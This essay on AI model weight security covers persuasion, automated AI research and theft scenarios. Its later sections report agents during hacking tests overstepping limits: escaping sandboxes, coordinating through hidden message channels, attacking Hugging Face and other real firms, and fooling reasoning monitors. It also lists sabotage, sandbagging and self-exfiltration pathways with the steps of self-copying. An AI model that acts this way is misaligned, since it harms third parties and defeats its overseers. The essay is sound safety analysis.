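| Harm | What limits it most | Could a stolen model cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mass political persuasion | Getting people's attention | Yes, but cheaper models do nearly as well |
| Targeted fraud or recruitment | Finding targets, winning their trust and getting paid | Yes, but accounts and open models are usually enough |
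| Slow influence by a popular assistant | The developer's choices, and users' ability to switch | No |

Little of the work in a fraud operation that OpenAI traced to Cambodia depended on an exceptional model. Social media adverts offered young Indonesian men a dating service. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist then sent them to Telegram, where human operators used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing them for larger and larger payments. The operators' own messages suggested that they were handling hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI couldn't confirm this. Open models can also write and translate such messages.

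A spy trying to recruit an official has a somewhat stronger reason to steal a model's weights. OpenAI found accounts, probably in China, that drafted emails to US state officials and policy analysts in the name of a consulting firm. An intelligence agency with a few valuable targets might want the most persuasive model available, and would prefer that no American company saw the targets' names. But it can already get that privacy by running an open model on its own computers, so a stolen model would help only to the extent that it was better.

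Slow influence by an assistant happens entirely through deployments the developer has approved. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, some of them about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) warn that a developer could tilt political contests by deciding which positions its models will argue for, even if both sides had equal access to the models. Someone who steals the weights can't do this, because the users are talking to the developer's copy.

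The number of users can matter more than the strength of the effect. Suppose a propagandist gets 100,000 people to have a long conversation and shifts each person's views by 10 points. An assistant that shifted the views of 100 million users by only a tenth of a point would produce ten times as much total change, and hardly anyone would notice.

Weight security could help against this third harm in one situation, where an outsider or an employee secretly alters the weights to change what the assistant tells people. But it is easier to change an assistant's answers by editing its written instructions, which leaves the weights untouched. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and the company blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions.

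### Are Google's reasons good ones?

Google calls its manipulation threshold exploratory, but it gives two reasons for recommending only SL2+: the harm builds slowly, and society can defend itself.

The fading effects in the 2026 study support the first reason, since a propagandist who wants lasting change has to keep reaching the same people, which gives others time to respond. But effects that fade can still matter in an election. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment, published in Nature, in which about six minutes with a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. Someone who did this in the last week of a close campaign would need the effect to last only a few days. Fraud may not need a lasting effect either, because a victim who realises what happened may still not get the money back.

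The second reason depends on which social defences Google has in mind. We can't rely on people to notice false claims. In the 2026 study, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants thought the persuader had lied. Defences that reduce a propagandist's reach, such as removing fake accounts, look more promising, because a lack of reach seems to have been the main limit on the operations OpenAI found.

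Google's conclusion in favour of modest weight security still seems right, mainly because a thief would gain little over using models anyone can download. This is a better argument than either of Google's reasons, and it applies even where the harm is fast and the defences are poor.

### OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, listed persuasion as one of four risks to measure before releasing a model. The April 2025 version dropped it. OpenAI said persuasion didn't fit its new criteria for severe harm, one of which was that the harm be either immediate or impossible to remedy. That criterion resembles Google's point about speed. OpenAI also said that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, and that it would rely instead on investigating misuse and on rules against using its products to manipulate political views.

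Critics thought the danger was greater than this change implied. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune that it looked like a mistake given that models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch of the Brookings Institution said it did not account for the people most at risk, such as children and those under authoritarian governments.

OpenAI's case about theft and severe harm is reasonable, since better weight security would do little about persuasion. But measuring an ability is useful even if current results are reassuring. OpenAI's framework has no threshold for persuasion, so it doesn't require the company to check whether a new model is far more persuasive than its predecessors. Google kept a threshold, and the manipulation results it published for Gemini 3 Pro are based on the method that Akbulut and colleagues describe.

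### What would make theft matter more

Stronger weight security would be worthwhile if a dangerous persuasive ability appeared only in the largest models and other developers couldn't reproduce it. So far, larger models have been only moderately more persuasive. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared 720 messages from 24 models and found that each increase in size added less persuasiveness than the last.

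The later version of GPT-4o is better evidence for worrying about theft. OpenAI's undisclosed training made it 3.5 points more persuasive, and a thief who took the weights would have gained that persuasiveness without knowing how OpenAI trained the model. Training Llama on persuasive conversations did not make it more persuasive, which suggests that copying a persuasive model's answers may not be enough to reproduce the ability. But open models usually catch up within months, so this kind of advantage would have to last much longer than most to change the verdict.

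The ability to influence someone over months of conversation would be more worrying than a few extra points of persuasion in a nine-minute chat. The 2026 study leaves open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or increase it. Researchers could test whether theft matters by giving the best closed and open models the same instructions and the same system for choosing replies, having them talk to similar groups of people for several months, and comparing their influence at the end. If the closed model stayed far ahead after developers of open models had tried to catch up, protection well above SL2+ would make sense.

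### Which defences work

Social media companies are best placed to limit mass persuasion because they control the accounts and recommendations that bring posts to people's attention. They can remove networks of fake accounts no matter which model wrote the posts. They can also limit how fast new accounts send messages. This might remove some of AI's advantage, since the models lost theirs when they had to write short, slow replies, but the experiment changed length and speed together, so it doesn't show whether a speed limit alone would work. Private messaging is also harder to police, and an operator with thousands of accounts can spread messages among them.

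Monitoring by AI developers catches some operations but can't stop one that moves to an open model, as the campaign against Japan's prime minister apparently did. It can still reveal useful information. In that case, the user exposed a much larger effort by asking ChatGPT to edit its progress reports, and OpenAI could then look for matching activity elsewhere. For fraud, monitoring by banks and advertising companies may be more valuable, because scammers need to find victims and collect their money whatever model they use.

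Research cited in the 2026 study found that labelling a message as AI-written didn't make it less persuasive. Labels may have other uses, such as letting people avoid a conversation with a machine, but propagandists are unlikely to add them voluntarily. General warnings about AI also look weak, because participants were poor at recognising false claims. Specific warnings are more promising against fraud. For example, the FBI has described fake law firms that offer to recover scam victims' money, and a person who knows that trick can refuse to pay without judging how convincing the messages are.

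None of these measures does much about an assistant that slants its own answers. Addressing that requires limits on the developer, such as rules about which political positions the assistant may promote and a record of every change to its instructions. Outside researchers could also ask the assistant to argue both sides of many issues and compare the results. Such tests are more useful when they run them than when the developer does, because the developer controls the product and may benefit from the slant.

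## Automated AI research: models that developers keep for themselves

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed Model 2, which was somewhat more capable than any model it had released. Staff use Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, generating data and autonomous tasks, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 is one of many exploratory models it trains but doesn't intend to release. thezvi gives other plausible reasons for keeping it in-house, including that a release might help competitors speed up.

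Outsiders can't buy an account for Model 2, so they can't misuse it as customers or distil it. Someone who wanted the model would have to steal the weights or break into Anthropic's systems and use it there. A break-in is possible, since contractors gained access to Mythos Preview without permission. But a research programme needs months of heavy use, and Anthropic would probably notice and cut off the intruder's access. Stealing the weights is therefore the main way a rival could get such a model, and a rival would probably want it mostly for AI research.

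### How close Model 2 came to replacing researchers

Anthropic's CoBench tests whether a model can find the root cause of problems that the company's researchers have already solved. It contains 449 real problems, according to *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故* (吕, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

| Model | CoBench score |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
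| Model 2 | 62.8% |
| Anthropic's estimate for a model that could fully replace its research staff | At least 85% |

Model 2 solved about 56 more problems than Mythos 5 and would have needed to solve about 100 more to reach 85%. It scored only about 1.5 points higher on Anthropic's broader index of abilities, a lead that thezvi equates to about a month of progress. Model 2's advantage therefore seems to lie mostly in the kind of work that Anthropic's own staff do.

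The CoBench scores understate how well all these models handle ordinary research problems, because Anthropic left out problems that Mythos Preview could reliably solve. CoBench also tests only one part of research, finding out why something went wrong. A model that does this well may still be poor at deciding which experiments are worth running.

Anthropic judged that its models were still below its threshold for automated research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if automation doubles the pace of AI progress. In an example from Anthropic's policy, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined gain of ninefold. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 81-fold.

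AI research alone doesn't quickly produce more chips. If computing power still grew only threefold in a year, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold to reach the 81-fold threshold, which is three normal years of progress on algorithms. Anthropic treats even this high threshold only as an early warning. thezvi quotes the scenario Anthropic worries about most, in which the combined gain in one year is between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold. At the normal rate of ninefold a year, gains of that size would take between 3 and 10.5 years.

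In its report on Mythos 5.1, which came out in September, Anthropic again found no sustained doubling. It wrote that the model often states guesses as facts, exaggerates how complete its work is and fails to verify important claims. If Model 2 has similar faults, they would probably hurt a thief more than they hurt Anthropic, because a weaker laboratory has fewer people who can catch the mistakes.

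### How a stolen model could speed up a rival's research

A rival with the weights and enough chips could use them in a cycle:

1. It runs hundreds or thousands of copies of the stolen model. Each copy proposes ideas for better AI and writes the code to test them.
2. The copies test the ideas by training small models, and keep the changes that make training cheaper or the results better.
3. The rival combines those changes and trains a larger, stronger model.
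4. The stronger model takes over the research, and the cycle begins again.

The stolen model doesn't need to have been trained on pathogens or hacking, because the models it helps build can be trained on those subjects. The rival can also leave out the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic's policy gives a similar reason for assessing AI research before other fields: faster AI progress could make all the other threats develop very quickly.

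AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, a 2025 study of how fast AI might improve once it does its own research, explains why software matters most in this cycle. A developer can use a better algorithm almost immediately, in its next training run, but a better chip takes a long time to manufacture in large numbers. So a thief can't quickly get more chips, but better algorithms might let it do much more with the ones it has.

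Nobody knows how much automation would speed up AI research. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites interviews with AI researchers that suggest research could become two to 20 times faster, and an estimate by the researcher Tom Davidson that capabilities could increase a thousandfold in a year. A thief would probably get a smaller speedup from a stolen model than its developer would.

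### What holds a thief back

The most important limit is computing power, because both the copies of the model and the experiments they propose need chips. A thief who ran ten thousand copies but could test only a handful of ideas a week would leave most of their ideas untested.

A thief also lacks the developer's experiment records and internal tools. An automated researcher at Anthropic can search years of past experiments, including the failures, and use tools that staff built for it. Without those records, the thief's copies would repeat many experiments that the developer already knows don't work. This disadvantage is partly why Google recommends SL3 rather than SL4 for models that only speed up research.

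A stolen model also falls behind as the developer builds better ones. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and announced Mythos Preview two months later, and thezvi describes the difference between them as worth several release cycles. A state that stole Opus 4.6 in February would have been well behind by April. But an intruder who kept access to the developer's network could steal each new model as it appeared.

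### Two thieves with different computing power

Suppose two states steal the same research model. One has 100,000 chips and the other has 10,000. Each uses a fifth of its chips to run copies of the model and the rest for experiments. Each experiment occupies 800 chips for a week, and one experiment in fifty produces a useful improvement. After finding twenty improvements, each state moves the chips it used for experiments to training a stronger model, which takes 560,000 chip-weeks (a chip-week is one chip working for one week).

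| | State with 100,000 chips | State with 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the model, at eleven chips each | About 1,800 | About 180 |
| Experiments per week | 100 | 10 |
| Time to find twenty improvements | 10 weeks | 100 weeks |
| Time to train the stronger model | 7 weeks | 70 weeks |
| Total | 17 weeks | 170 weeks |

If somebody publishes an equally capable open model 26 weeks after the theft, the larger state will already have finished its stronger model and be nine weeks into the next cycle, while the smaller state will have found about five improvements. The theft helps both equally in the sense that each gets its stronger model 26 weeks earlier than if it had waited for the open model. But the larger state's model arrives after 17 weeks and may rival the developer's best, whereas the smaller state's takes more than three years and will almost certainly be obsolete.

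In practice, a tenth of the chips would probably yield more than a tenth of the progress, because the first improvements are usually the easiest to find. Either state could also continue training the stolen model, which would save much of the cost of building a new one. Both effects would help the smaller state, but they would do little for a criminal gang that rents 800 chips, because the gang couldn't run the model and even one of these experiments at the same time.

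For automated research, the thieves who matter are states and perhaps very large companies. Unlike in the biological case, the actors who could exploit a stolen model are also the ones most able to steal it.

### Why know-how may matter as much as the weights

A developer's research methods may be as valuable to a rival as its model. Suppose the developer in the example has already found the twenty improvements, and the two states steal a description of them instead of the weights. The states can skip the experiments and start training immediately, so the larger one finishes in 7 weeks rather than 17, and the smaller one in 70 rather than 170.

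This assumes that the thieves can make the methods work from a description, which is often hard. A change that helps one company's model may fail in another's code, and the engineers who made it work may not have written down every step. Stealing the weights also has an advantage, since a research model can discover things that the developer hasn't. But know-how stays useful for longer, because a thief can apply a better training method to several generations of models without a copy of the original model.

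RAND's July 2026 report covers what it calls algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Its 44 attack vectors fall into nine categories, as the 38 for weights did. A developer can keep weights in a few guarded places, but insights are in source code, documents, messages and people's heads. A visitor might pick one up from a few lines on a screen, so limits on outgoing data are useless for protecting them.

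RAND proposes five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, based on the same five classes of attacker as its security levels for weights. The first two mostly extend ordinary company security and telling people only what they need to know. At ISL3, a company formally classifies its secrets, separates its networks and adds controls on insiders and suppliers. ISL4 and ISL5 could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Some of these measures might take years to prepare and need the government's help.

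The main principle throughout is compartmentalisation, dividing up the work so that few people know a complete method. This makes research harder, because people get ideas from colleagues who work on other things. A company that hires academics and lets them talk to one another freely would have to change a great deal to reach ISL4. RAND doesn't say which insights deserve this protection and leaves each organisation to weigh the drawbacks.

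A developer that protected only its weights to SL4 would therefore give a state good reason to target its staff instead. The developer would still benefit from protecting the weights, because a thief with both the method and the model is better off than a thief with only one of them. But strong weight security for a research model is probably less valuable than it looks when considered on its own.

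### The case for state-proof security

thezvi thinks it would be extremely bad if anybody stole Model 2, which Anthropic's present security isn't designed to keep from a state. Protection may also get harder. rud.is reports that Anthropic expects more openings for attackers as it adds computing capacity at providers whose security varies, and expects attackers to improve faster than defences do.

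Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 work on securing model weights, wants the US government to step in. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* gives two reasons why companies won't spend enough on security by themselves. First, a company bears only part of the damage from theft or sabotage. If a foreign government hides a flaw in a model to exploit during a war, for instance, the company's peacetime profits don't suffer. Second, a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind competitors that don't.

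Nevo proposes a two- to three-year national programme led by the White House. Government agencies would help companies check their software, develop hardware that resists tampering, and screen staff. Every quarter, teams from the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command would attack important AI systems using the methods of a hostile state, including physical break-ins and previously unknown software flaws.

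The most expensive part is a data centre that could make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a top-priority state operation. Nevo says no such data centre exists. The government would first build small pilot sites that run finished models but don't do the main stage of training. Full-scale sites would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and operate them with private partners.

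In an emergency, a pilot site could securely store a model that turned out to be dangerous after training. It would be less suited to an automated researcher, because a model is harder to protect while it is working than while it is stored. To be useful, an automated researcher has to launch experiments on thousands of chips, so either the experiments have to run inside the secure site or the model needs a connection out of it.

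Nevo wants the tools to be ready before anyone decides whether to use all of them. This is a good answer to the complaint that SL5 would slow companies down, since preparing the tools costs money but doesn't restrict research. Preparing early also makes sense because some of the work takes years to plan. A first version of an SL5 standard, published in May 2026, concentrates on measures with these long lead times, such as constructing facilities and buying hardware. Its developers want to keep SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, and think that requires starting now. They also expect that some measures may need government involvement.

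Another argument for strong security is that theft could make a race more dangerous. Suppose a developer is twelve months ahead of its nearest rival. It could spend six months testing a new model and still be first. If the rival steals enough to cut the lead to three months, six months of testing would leave the developer three months behind. In the scenario that accompanies the *Takeoff Forecast*, China steals an American company's research model. The company later finds evidence that a newer model may be working against it, and in one of the two endings it continues anyway, largely because its Chinese rival is close behind.

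That is a story, so it can't show how likely such a theft is. The argument also depends on what a developer does with its lead, because a lead adds no safety if the developer uses it to go faster. Axios quotes an analyst, ChrisGPT, as saying that Anthropic would probably reach human-level AI first if it didn't pause internally while others slowed down.

### Is there enough time?

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, doubts that weight security is the best priority. He also doubts that developers can secure weights against state attackers in time without something like a pause.

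The dates strongly support the second doubt. Nevo's programme would take at least two years, and the SL5 standard targets 2028 or 2029. Anthropic already reported early signs of acceleration in August 2026. If a model that can automate research arrives in 2027, the secure data centres won't be ready unless someone delays the model.

Security below SL5 is still worth having. SL4 would probably force a leading state to use one of the few top-priority operations it can run. Delaying a theft also helps. If the larger state in the example needs six more months to steal the research model, an equally good open model will be about to appear by the time it succeeds, so it will gain almost nothing from the theft.

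Security and a pause also support each other. A pause would give developers time to build secure sites, and if a developer paused with weak security, a state might steal its model and keep developing it. Karnofsky's second doubt is therefore best read as an argument for doing both, and against promising SL5 by a date that depends on nobody slowing down.

The first doubt is harder to answer because skilled security staff are scarce, and the people who could bring a company from SL3 to SL4 could also work on controlling what its models do inside the company. Whether weight security should take priority depends on how much of the danger comes from thieves and how much from the developer.

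### Does strong security concentrate power?

If only two or three companies have automated researchers and nobody can steal them, those companies could get far ahead of everyone else, including their own governments. Anthropic's risk report describes a similar risk, in which an authoritarian regime builds a self-reinforcing lead in AI and turns it into military power and surveillance. A company, or a few people who run one, could in principle do the same. thezvi complains that Anthropic's planned safeguards for automated research, including its security projects, don't address concentration of power.

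One reply is that theft is a bad way to share power. The thief would most likely be a large state, which would probably keep the model to itself. The public would then face two powerful organisations instead of one, and the race between them would be more hurried. Someone very worried about a single company dominating might still prefer that outcome, but theft is a strange thing to rely on because nobody can choose who steals the model.

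Security and secrecy are also separate decisions. A developer can guard its weights closely and still sell access to anyone, as Anthropic and OpenAI do with most of their models. Outsiders lack Model 2 because Anthropic chose not to release it. But good security makes it easier to withhold a model for a long time, so the objection has some merit.

A more direct remedy is to limit what insiders can do. The controls Anthropic recommends would apply even to a chief executive. They also have to cover internal tools that have fewer restrictions than the public products, and insiders who secretly modify a model. Outside review would help too, but thezvi notes that the trust overseeing Anthropic could have asked for an external review of the August report and didn't.

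Moving the models into government-owned data centres would shift some power from companies to whoever controls the government. Compartmentalisation makes staff less likely to notice that their employer is misusing their work, because they see only a small part of it. RAND's higher security levels would therefore be safer if someone independent could see the work across compartments.

A company should still make its weights hard to steal, but the problems above are a reason to distrust a plan that stops spies and does nothing to protect other people from the company.

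### When the developer's own use is the danger

The developer of a research model can take every step that a thief would take with a stolen copy, and can take it first. The developer also has the surrounding tools, the people who understand the model, and more chips than most thieves. If very fast AI progress is dangerous in itself, the developer is most likely to cause it, and weight security doesn't stop permitted use.

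Developers have already begun to automate parts of AI research. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* reports that by June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. The essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the effective workforce of each leading American developer will grow within a few years from thousands to hundreds of thousands, almost all of it AI. Writing code is not the same as directing research, and Anthropic still thinks AI has less than doubled its overall rate of progress. But these are the first two steps of the cycle, and the model's rightful owner is carrying them out.

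Fast progress could do harm even if every model obeyed its users. Models might gain new abilities in biology or hacking before anyone had tested for them, and there would be even less time to build defences that take years. The models might also act on their own, and this danger grows as they do more of the work.

In the earlier invented example, better security reduced the risk from a state stealing an unreleased research model by 1.2 percentage points. Suppose the developer's own use of the model carries a 5% chance of an equally bad outcome. Limits on that use would have to cut that chance by only about a quarter to do as much good as the security. If the chance were 1%, even limits that removed it entirely would do less good than the security.

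There are arguments for both figures. The developer moves first and has more computing power, which makes its own use more dangerous. But it also knows the model's faults and has staff working on safety, while a state that has just stolen a model and wants to catch up may take more risks with it. The developer's own use is probably the larger risk if it has a long lead and far more chips than any likely thief, but theft might well be the larger risk if a hostile state is close behind and has plenty of chips.

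Some measures do apply to the developer's own use of a model. thezvi reports that Anthropic reviewed Model 2 before using it widely inside the company, and began with a limited deployment in places with better controls. The review was much shorter than the one before a public release and consisted mostly of discussions among senior people. It seems that the internal review should be the longer one when a model's main danger comes from internal use. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic wants the world to keep the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. A slowdown would reduce this risk more directly than any other measure, if competitors slowed down too.

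People need to know how fast AI research is speeding up to judge when to slow it down. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out that ordinary capability tests may not show how much research AI is doing, or whether it speeds up capabilities work more than safety work. They propose tracking other signs, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital. If a company keeps shifting its spending from people to computing, AI is probably taking over the work.

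Outsiders currently depend heavily on the companies' own judgement. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February 2026 report, which covered models up to Claude Opus 4.6, didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research. For example, METR thought a survey on the use of the model provided little evidence, because the sample was small and people are bad at answering such questions accurately. By August, Anthropic could no longer distinguish its best models with its most concrete tests, and it said it was less confident than before. It has other internal measures of how much AI speeds up its research, but it removed many of them from the public version of the report because it considered them too sensitive.

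## Harm from inside the developer: the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, copies of them got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the company that hosts open models, without being told to. Neither company has reported that any weights left OpenAI, so even perfect weight security would not have prevented the harm.

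### How the models got out

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. OpenAI ran it without the filters it uses for customers, to measure the models' full ability. A research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and never meant to release did most of the hacking. The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol.

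Each copy ran as an agent, working through a task by itself on a computer OpenAI had set up for it. These computers had no direct internet connection, but agents could download software through an internal service. Some of the tasks were probably impossible, since 198 of them have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave messages for one another in the download service, and later found a previously unknown flaw in it that let them reach the internet.

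The agents found access keys online that Hugging Face users had left exposed. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took complete control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack log contained more than 17,000 events. Most of the actions failed. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee as saying that the agent only simulated the destructive commands it sent to the cloud systems.

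Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others. Some agents ran experiments that risked their own chance of passing because the results would help the group. Agents joined the attack even though their written reasoning showed that they recognised it as outside their task.

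OpenAI says the agents were looking for the answers. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many had already worked out the hidden text but expected the scorer to reject it because of how they had obtained it, which the scorer didn't actually check. On either account the agents were only trying to pass a test, which makes the incident less sinister than an escape attempt. But it is worrying that such a narrow goal led hundreds of agents to attack another company.

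### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the download service to move around the network, but the on-call staff let the run continue. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the service. They rebuilt it, and the hacking tests resumed two days later.

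Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, through monitoring software that uses AI to separate real threats from routine noise. Commercial models refused to help reconstruct the attack, so Hugging Face used an open model. When it announced the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 20 July, after another internal alert, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face access keys among files its agents had saved. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of those keys.

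OpenAI stopped the test and, by 23 July, had shut down the known versions of the research model and restricted access to their weights. It now requires risky tests to run on isolated virtual machines behind two separate network barriers. Monitoring software scans the models' written reasoning and alerts staff. Staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

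OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. But staff received the June alert and let the run continue, so the rule about pausing probably matters more than the better monitoring. METR can't settle this because it agreed not to examine OpenAI's response or its planned fixes.

### Did any weights leave OpenAI?

OpenAI's detailed account of what the agents took lists access keys, code and data, but not model weights. However, OpenAI never explicitly says that no weights were taken. An agent's commands normally run on a different computer from the one that holds its weights, so getting out of the test computer does not give the agent its weights.

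On 19 July the agents gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, including access keys for the company's security-monitoring software, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. The weights may have stayed where they were because taking them would not have helped anyone pass ExploitGym, rather than because the defences around them would have stopped the agents.

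Weight security was still useful after the intrusion. OpenAI (2026) says it deactivated and encrypted the research model and cut off researchers' access to it, so nobody could casually restart it.

### Similar incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs that found six in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told Claude it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in test environments built by Irregular, an outside company, had left a connection open.

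In one case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used access keys from one of them to get into a security company's database. In another, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, and continued after recognising that the company was real. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but it usually kept going when Anthropic reran parts of that episode.

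Anthropic at first mostly blamed the test set-up, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later decided it had trusted those statements too much. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 went on attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue. A wider search also found a fourth incident, from January 2026.

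Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the models are much less reliable when they get stuck. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident in which the only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models always stated first, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so they might behave better on real systems.

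Meta reported a similar case in August. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Irregular had accidentally given one of Meta's models internet access, and the model exploited a flaw in an outside service. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta promised a full account once it had investigated.

In three incidents, Google's model guessed passwords or used login details it found in public. Willison (2026) notes that Google knew about them in July but said nothing publicly until the Wall Street Journal asked in September. Google explained its silence by saying that the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it identified the target as a real company. If other developers have reasoned the same way, there are probably more undisclosed incidents.

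Like OpenAI's models, Anthropic's looked elsewhere when they could not reach their assigned target, and a company that runs thousands of tests will keep producing broken ones. This makes it hard to accept OpenAI's description of its own case as an outlier that needed several unusual conditions at once.

### Could a model copy itself out?

In none of the three cases that Anthropic first reported did Claude try to copy its own weights to an outside computer. For a model to run beyond its developer's control in this way, it would have to:

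1. gain access to the file or to a machine that holds it;
2. move terabytes of data out before anyone noticed;
3. find enough chips to run on, and either pay for them or break into someone else's data centre;
4. keep running there without the owner or the authorities shutting it down.

Weight security addresses the first two steps, and the July incident gives some idea of how much it could help. One file the agents took was 731 megabytes, and a two-terabyte set of weights would be about 2,700 times as large. Under an output limit of one gigabyte an hour, at most 72 gigabytes, or 3.6% of those weights, could have left during the three-day attack on Hugging Face.

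The later steps are harder to rely on. Mythos 5 tried several ways of getting money to pay for a phone number, and all of them failed, so it probably couldn't have rented a rack of chips. But models that can take over dozens of production servers might be able to steal computing power instead, and they will get better at it. Stopping a model before its weights leave is much easier than finding it afterwards.

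Unlike most thieves, a model already works inside the company, often with accounts that staff have given it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists models hacking their way out as a risk alongside ordinary weight theft. In a security drive that began in April, Anthropic cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights. It also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. Restricting automated accounts is especially important here because an agent is likely to be using them.

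### Harm while the weights stay put

The Hugging Face attack shows that a model can do damage from its developer's own machines. A model could also start extra copies of itself there, outside the systems that monitor it, without the weights leaving those machines. Weight security only partly reduces these risks. Strict limits on who can load the weights make unauthorised copies harder to start, and blocking network connections makes it harder to attack outside targets. But OpenAI had already blocked direct internet access, and the agents got out through a service that staff had left reachable for good reasons.

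A model that quietly sabotages research is even harder to deal with. Suppose staff ask a model to test whether a new training method makes its successor more honest. The model could choose easy questions, report that the method works, and leave the successor's faults in place. It would do all this within its permitted access, and the result would look like ordinary mediocre work.

This possibility matters more as developers let models check other models. METR had over a thousand very long transcripts to read, so it gave much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. There is no sign that the model slanted its answers, but the researchers could not have read all the transcripts themselves to check.

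Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists eight pathways by which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, and only one of them is self-copying.

| Pathway | What the model would do | Does weight security help? |
|---|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging | Do safety research less well than it could | No |
| Targeted sabotage | Spoil particular safety projects | No |
| Code backdoors | Leave hidden openings in software for later models to use | Hardly |
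| Poisoned training data | Slip in material that gives later models bad aims | Hardly |
| Self-exfiltration | Copy its weights out and run elsewhere | Yes |
| Rogue internal deployment | Keep running unmonitored on the developer's machines | In part |
| Sabotage at other AI developers | Spoil research for a customer that builds AI | No |
| Sabotage in governments | Distort the decisions of officials who rely on it | No |

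An earlier version of the list, in a 2025 pilot report that METR reviewed, included a ninth pathway: leaks that sabotage the developer.

The list counts kinds of harm, not their likelihood, so the single "yes" doesn't mean weight security removes an eighth of the risk. Self-copying could be worse than most of the others because it may be impossible to reverse. The Hugging Face attack doesn't fit neatly into any of the eight. The nearest is rogue internal deployment, since the agents kept regaining administrator access to OpenAI's systems. But they were doing an assigned test and had no apparent plan to stay. The list is built around models with bad long-term aims, so it can leave out harm from a model that will do almost anything to finish its task.

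The incidents did affect Anthropic's assessment. In August it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", Axios reports. thezvi found some of the August risk report alarming, but credited the company for disclosing much that it could have withheld, assuming it had not left out the worst.

Anthropic recommends access limits and code review against sabotage. A developer could also plant known errors in a project to see whether the model reports them, or have people and unrelated models repeat a sample of its results. Monitoring a model's written reasoning is useful but not enough. Anthropic found that its newer reasoning monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor also accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation. A separate system that blocks dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught this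 kind of behaviour.

### Staff who don't need to steal

People who already have permission to use a model don't need to steal its weights. If an engineer asked an unfiltered internal version of the model for help with an attack, weight security systems would record the request as normal use.

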